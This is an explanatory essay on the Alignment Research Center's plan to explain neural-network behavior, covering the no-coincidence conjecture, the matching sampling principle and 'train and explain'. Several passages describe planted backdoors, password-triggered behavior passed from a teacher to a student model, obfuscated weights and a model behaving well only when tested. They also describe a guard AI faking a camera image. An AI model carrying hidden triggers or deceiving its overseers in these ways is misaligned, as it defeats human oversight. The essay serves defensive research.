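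The reason doesn't have to be a proof. For example, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have an informal argument for why, but their only proof assumes strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

ARC applies the principle to neural networks. A trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network. ARC expects the structure of the weights to contain a reason for this, even if no person could follow it.

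### A conjecture about circuits

Gowers's principle is too vague to prove or refute, so the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a precise version. It concerns reversible circuits, whose gates never turn two different inputs into the same output. Each circuit takes and returns 3n bits. I'll say a circuit "avoids the pattern" if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

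For n = 5, the circuit has 15 bits, and 2^10 = 1,024 of its inputs end in five zeros. If the circuit scrambles its inputs thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that also ends in five zeros. The chance that none of them does is about

(31/32)^1024 ≈ 8 × 10^−15.

This treats the outputs as independent. A reversible circuit can't produce the same output for two different inputs, which lowers the figure for a truly random rearrangement to about 4.5 × 10^−15.

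If you pick a single circuit and it avoids the pattern, there is presumably a reason. A circuit that flips every bit, for example, avoids it because the final zeros all become ones. But if you tried a quadrillion random circuits and kept one that avoided the pattern, luck would be enough to explain it. Hilton, a researcher at ARC, makes the general point that if it takes ten bits to specify a possibility that has a 1% chance of happening, about ten of the 1,024 possibilities should happen, so it isn't surprising when one does.

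For a larger circuit, with n = 20, the chance of avoiding the pattern is about 10^−455,000. ARC suggests building random circuits from n² layers of n gates, each taking three bits as input. This allows fewer than 10^70,000 circuits for n = 20, so luck shouldn't produce even one that avoids the pattern.

The *computational no-coincidence conjecture* claims that there is an efficient checking program that takes a circuit and a piece of advice, such that

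- for every circuit that avoids the pattern, some reasonably short advice makes the checker accept it;
- for 99% of random circuits, no advice makes the checker accept.

The advice serves as the explanation. "Reasonably short" means its length grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size.

ARC first tried a simpler coincidence, a circuit that outputs 1 on every input. This isn't surprising, because many random circuits always give the same output. A checker could also do well without any advice by running the circuit on a few inputs. Sampling doesn't help with the final version, because a circuit might produce the pattern on so few inputs that a sample would miss them all.

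ARC's researchers looked at small circuits that avoid the pattern and could immediately see why they avoid it. They don't know whether this holds for larger circuits.

### Why 99% and not 100%

A yes-or-no question is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an efficient program can check, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. "Does this circuit ever produce the pattern?" is in NP because an input that produces the pattern is a certificate. If every circuit that never produces the pattern also had a short certificate of that fact, NP and coNP would be the same class. ARC's researchers, like most complexity theorists, think the two classes are different.

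The proof of this connection also links the conjecture to hidden triggers. It starts with any program A that reads n bits, x, and outputs 1 if x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. From A, it builds a reversible circuit that reads x, n spare bits and another n bits, z. The circuit leaves z unchanged if A(x) = 1 and flips every bit of z if A(x) = 0. When z starts as all zeros, it ends as all zeros only if x is a trigger. The circuit therefore avoids the pattern exactly when A has no trigger, so a perfect checker could certify that a program has none.

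The conjecture requires much less, since the checker only has to reject 99% of random circuits. The circuit built from A looks nothing like a random one, so the checker can accept it whether or not A has a trigger. ARC considers some mistakes inevitable. For example, a circuit might leave its first n bits unchanged and scramble the other 2n. About 37% of such circuits would avoid the pattern by chance, and the checker has to accept these, so it will probably accept many of the rest.

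Even a proof of the conjecture wouldn't give inspectors a way to find planted backdoors. The program described earlier compares a pseudorandom generator's output with a stored string. The checker must accept the corresponding circuit when the string is truly random and no trigger exists, but it may also accept the circuit when the string came from the generator and a trigger does exist.

De Bona (2025), in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, examines how close the 99% can get to 100%. The method uses the checker to catch its own mistakes:

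1. Start with a checker that wrongly accepts at most 1% of the circuits that produce the pattern.
2. Translate each circuit into a second circuit that produces the pattern only if the checker wrongly accepts the first. This is possible because a wrong acceptance has a short certificate, namely the advice that fooled the checker and an input that produces the pattern.
3. Accept the original circuit only if the checker accepts both.
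4. Treat this as a new checker and repeat.

De Bona assumes that each round catches at least a fraction δ of the remaining mistakes, so after m rounds the error rate is at most 1% × (1 − δ)^m. With δ = 0.1, 88 rounds are enough to bring it below one in a million. But the translations can make the checker much slower. If each round squares the bound on its running time, 88 rounds raise that bound to the power 2^88.

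If removing the errors took little computation, they could be removed entirely, and the conjecture would imply that NP equals coNP. ARC's researchers doubt that anyone will find such a simple proof of that implication. One of them found the version that requires more computation plausible but saw no particular reason to believe the assumption about δ.

De Bona leans toward thinking the conjecture is false. Refuting it would also settle one of the hardest open problems in computer science by proving that NP and coNP differ. ARC suspects that if the conjecture is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, because no proof could rule out that some circuit avoids the pattern by luck. People may therefore have to decide whether to rely on the conjecture without ever having a proof either way.

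### A version for neural networks

To state a similar conjecture about networks, you need random networks whose outputs behave like independent coin flips. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) works out which very wide networks behave this way. The answer depends on the nonlinear step σ.

Suppose that two inputs give values with correlation k at some layer. With suitably scaled random weights, the correlation at the next layer is

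C(k) = average of σ(z₁)σ(z₂) / average of σ(z)²,

where z₁ and z₂ are standard Gaussian numbers with correlation k, and z is a single standard Gaussian number. If σ(z) has a positive average, even unrelated inputs become correlated. For ReLU, C(0) = 1/π ≈ 0.32. Subtracting the average from ReLU removes this effect. For two inputs that start with a correlation of 0.5, the formula gives:

| Layers passed | ReLU | ReLU minus its average |
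|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |

With ReLU, the correlation approaches 1 as layers are added, so a deep random network gives nearly the same output for every input. The correlation approaches 0 with the shifted version. Dunbar and Aaronson prove that this happens exactly when σ is nonlinear and has an average of zero, as tanh does.

They propose using such networks in place of reversible circuits. The rare property would be that no input in a given set makes every output negative. With five outputs and 1,024 inputs, assuming independence would again give a probability of about 8 × 10^−15.

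This theorem is a first step, since its proof ignores some small effects of finite width and the width may have to grow exponentially with depth. The theorem bounds how far the outputs are from independent, but even a small distance could be much larger than 10^−15, so it doesn't show that the rare property is as rare as independence predicts. The networks it covers are also unlike most of those that people train, since plain ReLU favors simple functions and fails the test.

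Dunbar and Aaronson think that if the conjecture is false, inscrutable circuits can be common, and we should expect to find them inside AI models. That seems too strong to me, because the conjecture fails if every checker that rejects 99% of random circuits also misses some circuits that avoid the pattern. Those missed circuits could be so rare that training never produces one.

### Searching while the network trains

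Even if every behavior has an explanation, finding it could take far longer than training the network. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* (Alignment Research Center, 2022), Christiano argued that developers might be able to find explanations while they train the network.

The simplest version of his argument assumes that an explanation needs no more numbers than the network has weights. GPT-3, an early large language model, has 175 billion weights, so on this assumption an explanation of why it connects the words "happy" and "smile" might fit into 175 billion numbers. Nobody could read an explanation that long, but a computer could search for it.

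If training worked by trying random networks until one did well, finding an explanation by trying random ones would take no longer. If training made small random changes and kept the improvements, you could start with a good explanation of the current network and update it after each change. The search would still take little compute as long as the explanation never had to change more than the network did. Gradient descent is harder to analyze, but Christiano thinks the argument would probably carry over.

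He also gives a counterexample to the assumption about size. In the Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off depending on how many of their neighbors are on. The rules take perhaps 200 bits to state. But some patterns, such as *gliders*, move across the grid and can create correlations that aren't obvious from the rules. Explaining such a correlation requires describing the pattern behind it, and a pattern of 250 cells could take more bits to describe than the rules.

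Christiano replies that a pattern can cause a large correlation only if it often forms by itself. A search that uses as much computation on random grids as the model does should therefore find it. The explanation is longer than the rules but still quick to find.

This reply works for common behaviors. But a pattern that forms once in 10^20 grids causes no noticeable correlation, and the search would almost certainly never find it. A trigger protected by a 128-bit secret is even rarer, so the search would need some other clue, such as a record of training adding the trigger.

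Christiano said in 2022 that he had neither a strong argument that the search would always be feasible nor a compelling counterexample. He also thought developers might have a worse problem if the search failed. Suppose an AI guards a room, and a camera shows that the people inside are safe. The AI could produce that image by protecting them or by tampering with the camera. If no efficient method can tell these two mechanisms apart, developers couldn't train a system to report the difference, even with perfect examples of both.

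This problem has a small version in number theory. To test quickly whether an odd number N is prime, one can check whether 2^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. Every odd prime passes, but so do a few other numbers, such as 341 = 11 × 31. Mathematicians have found better tests, but Christiano wanted to know whether a mechanical procedure could start from a test like this and find a way to distinguish the primes from the numbers that pass for some other reason.

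In 2026 he called it very likely that explanations exist, but he remained more doubtful that anyone could find them efficiently. His main reason for hope is the history of mathematics, in which people have discovered thousands of surprising facts by hand and reliably explained them by hand too.

### Matching random sampling

To search for explanations automatically, ARC needs a way to judge them. Since 2025 it has used the *matching sampling principle*, which compares two estimates of the network's average output, one based on an explanation and the other on running the network. If the output is 1 when a second program classifies the network's action as catastrophic and 0 otherwise, the average is the probability of a catastrophe.

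Sampling runs the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averages the outputs. The expected squared error of this average is ε² times the variance of the output. With ε = 0.01, sampling takes 10,000 runs. If a behavior occurs on 1% of inputs, the estimate of its frequency will typically be off by about 0.1 percentage points.

The principle claims that every network architecture has an estimator that can do as well. For any setting of the weights, there should be an explanation, not much longer than the list of weights, with which the estimator

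- takes no longer than the 1/ε² runs would, up to a constant factor;
- has an average squared error no larger than that of sampling;
- is *mechanistic*, meaning roughly that it reasons from the network's structure and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones.

ARC noticed that an explanation could satisfy its first version of this principle by just stating the answer. In the current version, the network's input has two parts, c and x, and the estimator must predict the network's average output over x for a randomly chosen c. The explanation usually can't list all the answers because there are far too many values of c.

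ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it gives an example. Suppose the explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, and the estimator then tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1, while a mechanistic estimator would put it at 100/2^n, where 2^n is the number of possible inputs, because nothing in the explanation connects the tested inputs to the others. If the network does output 1 everywhere, the estimator needs to be given the reason. This strictness is useful against a model that behaves well only during testing.

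Knowing the structure can also make rare events much easier to estimate. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million, and an explanation shows that they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Estimating this by sampling alone would take about 10^18 runs, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million.

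Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak standard for rare behavior, though. If a behavior has probability p, an estimator that always answers 0 has a squared error of p², while sampling has an expected squared error of ε²p(1 − p). Always answering 0 is therefore at least as accurate whenever p is below about ε². With 10,000 runs, an estimator could answer 0 for any behavior rarer than about 1 in 10,000 and still meet the standard.

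ARC aims only to match sampling in the worst case, because some networks contain randomness that no explanation can simplify. It expects that a mechanistic estimator that always matches sampling will do far better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure. The hope of catching a rare trigger depends on that expectation.

### What someone watching could see

Under the principle as stated, an explanation only has to exist. In a second version, which ARC calls "train and explain", an algorithm also has to find it. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into weights, with the seed determining the starting weights and every random choice during training. An explaining algorithm E receives the same seed and produces the explanation in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The explanations must meet the accuracy requirement on average over seeds. If E takes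 as long as T, explaining the network doubles the total computing time, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

Access to the seed s could defeat obfuscation, because the builder's secret would come from it. If T draws a signing key from s, E can draw the same key. If T then obfuscates a readable program, E can keep a copy of the readable version. Someone who has only the finished weights would have to break the cryptography to recover the key or the readable program.

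ARC's 2026 overview of its research, which gives one researcher's personal view, concludes that watching training is necessary because, if someone could obfuscate a model's weights, analyzing the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case. The plan is to record each new piece of structure as training adds it.

The overview applies this to knowledge as well as to secrets. Suppose a model learns in training that a chemical improves refrigerators but destroys the ozone layer, and its developers don't know this. An estimator without that fact would underestimate the danger of a plan to sell the chemical. If the explainer adds every fact to its explanation as the model learns it, the estimator will have the same facts as the model. Because of cryptographic arguments, the author thinks it is infeasible to extract all such facts from a finished model, but thinks an explainer could probably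 extract them during training.

I think this overstates what cryptography shows about ordinary models. The networks in the obfuscation theorems are all deliberately constructed. If ordinary training doesn't produce obfuscated networks, we might be able to explain the networks it does produce from their final weights alone. Watching the training would still help, because a small change to a network you already understand should be easier to explain than the whole network at once.

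What the explainer learns can be written as a compressed description of the network. ARC calls a program *efficiently compressible* if a much shorter program can rebuild it in time proportional to the original's length. ARC hopes to find an estimator that needs no explanation for anything that can't be compressed this way. For everything else, the explanation would be the compressed version.

The short description of an obfuscated network, with its obfuscator and seed, would be very hard for an outsider to recover, but the builder has it from the start. However, the obfuscator might take much longer to run than the time limit allows, in which case this description wouldn't count. Ordinary training also exceeds the limit, so AlphaZero's short description as a training program and a seed wouldn't count either. ARC isn't sure that an explainer could find a suitable compression as quickly as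 training finds the network.

The explainer also has to identify the mechanism in the training history. The principle allows a different explainer for each training algorithm, so whoever writes E for a known cryptographic construction can specify exactly where it should look for the key. Gradient descent has no comparable place to look, because it changes billions of weights a little at a time. A mechanism may form over thousands of steps without any single one looking important, as the circular algorithm did in Nanda and colleagues' addition network. ARC's overview says that its researchers don't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". It describes good toy examples as a priority and says that continued failure to find any would be a huge red flag.

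### Matolcsi's doubts

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher who raised the problem of brute facts, also doubts that every mathematical coincidence has a short explanation, though he finds the idea at least somewhat plausible.

ARC has in mind explanations like the usual argument that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. A number near N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If the primality of N and that of N + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability about 1/(ln N)². The sum of this over all N is infinite, so there should be infinitely many pairs. Nobody has proved this, but mathematicians find arguments of this type convincing.

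The most worrying possible exception Matolcsi raises is the Hadamard conjecture. This is the claim that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid of that size, filled with 1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect it to be true, but he and his colleagues at ARC couldn't find a simple argument for it. He thinks ARC is now more or less committed to believing that the conjecture is either false or has a simple explanation nobody has found, and he calls this an awkward basis for a safety plan.

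Matolcsi is even more doubtful that anyone can create a formal language for such arguments. Mathematicians have had formal systems for proofs for over a century but have nothing similar for informal arguments, which they have used for just as long. Creating one would revolutionize mathematics. When he wrote in 2025, ARC had made the project a low priority. He gave the ambitious version of ARC's plan roughly a 0% chance of working, while ARC's researchers usually gave it 10% to 20%.

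The matching sampling principle partly avoids the second objection. ARC can build estimators for particular kinds of network and compare them with sampling without first formalizing all informal reasoning. It did this with cumulant propagation on networks with random weights, but those networks needed no explanation. ARC still has to show how to write an explanation for a network with a lot of learned structure.

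The 2026 reply, apparently by Christiano, addresses Matolcsi's worry that a search would run out of time on irrelevant details. ARC no longer tries to choose which details to explain. For a network with a trillion weights, it now wants a single explanation with roughly a trillion numbers, covering all the structure that training put in. The explanation leaves out details with no structure, which the estimator computes as time allows, and its estimates get more accurate as its budget grows.

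According to the reply, the explanation is supposed to answer typical questions about the network. A question about something that takes n bits to pick out may require about n more bits of advice. For a network's behavior on one secret 256-bit trigger, those bits could amount to the trigger itself. An explainer could include the trigger if it saw it during training, but otherwise it might have no way to get it.

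Christiano describes the new plan as bolder and easier to prove wrong. He thinks that if it is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

### When the record is incomplete

"Train and explain" assumes that the explainer is present from the first training step. Companies often start from an existing model and train it further, so the explainer may be added too late. Matolcsi raises the case of a company that keeps refining a base model it trained in 2024. As he understood ARC's position, this could make the plan fail, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model from scratch.

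If the company had kept the seed, the code and all the data, it could in principle repeat the original training with an explainer watching. This would take at least as much computation as the original run. It may also fail to reproduce the same weights, because large training runs spread their arithmetic over many chips, and small differences in rounding can build up. Saving the weights after every step of the original run would avoid this problem, but a trillion weights at two bytes each fill 2 terabytes, so a million steps would fill 2 million terabytes.

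An outsider also has to trust whoever kept the training record, because ARC doesn't require the estimator to verify an explanation. If a training program tries many random networks and keeps one that behaves unusually by pure luck, the explainer can detect and report this but can't give a short proof. ARC has considered requiring explanations that the estimator can check, but the estimator would then need extra time in proportion to the number of weights, or about a trillion times as long for a large model. Unverified explanations are acceptable for a developer who wants to understand its own model. They are much less useful to the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example, because a firm that plants a backdoor can also supply a false explanation.

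Models trained on the outputs of other models create another gap. ARC is willing to learn about training data by sampling, except when someone has deliberately poisoned it, on the grounds that gradient descent may have shaped a model to fool people but nothing has shaped nature that way. This reasoning doesn't apply to data from another model, because gradient descent shaped that model too.

The training history may also omit the secret. Suppose a teacher model picks a password, computes its hash, and writes training text telling a student model to behave differently whenever a prompt has that hash. If the student learns to follow this rule, someone who observed its training could see the rule and the hash, and could remove the rule, but would need the teacher's record to find the password.
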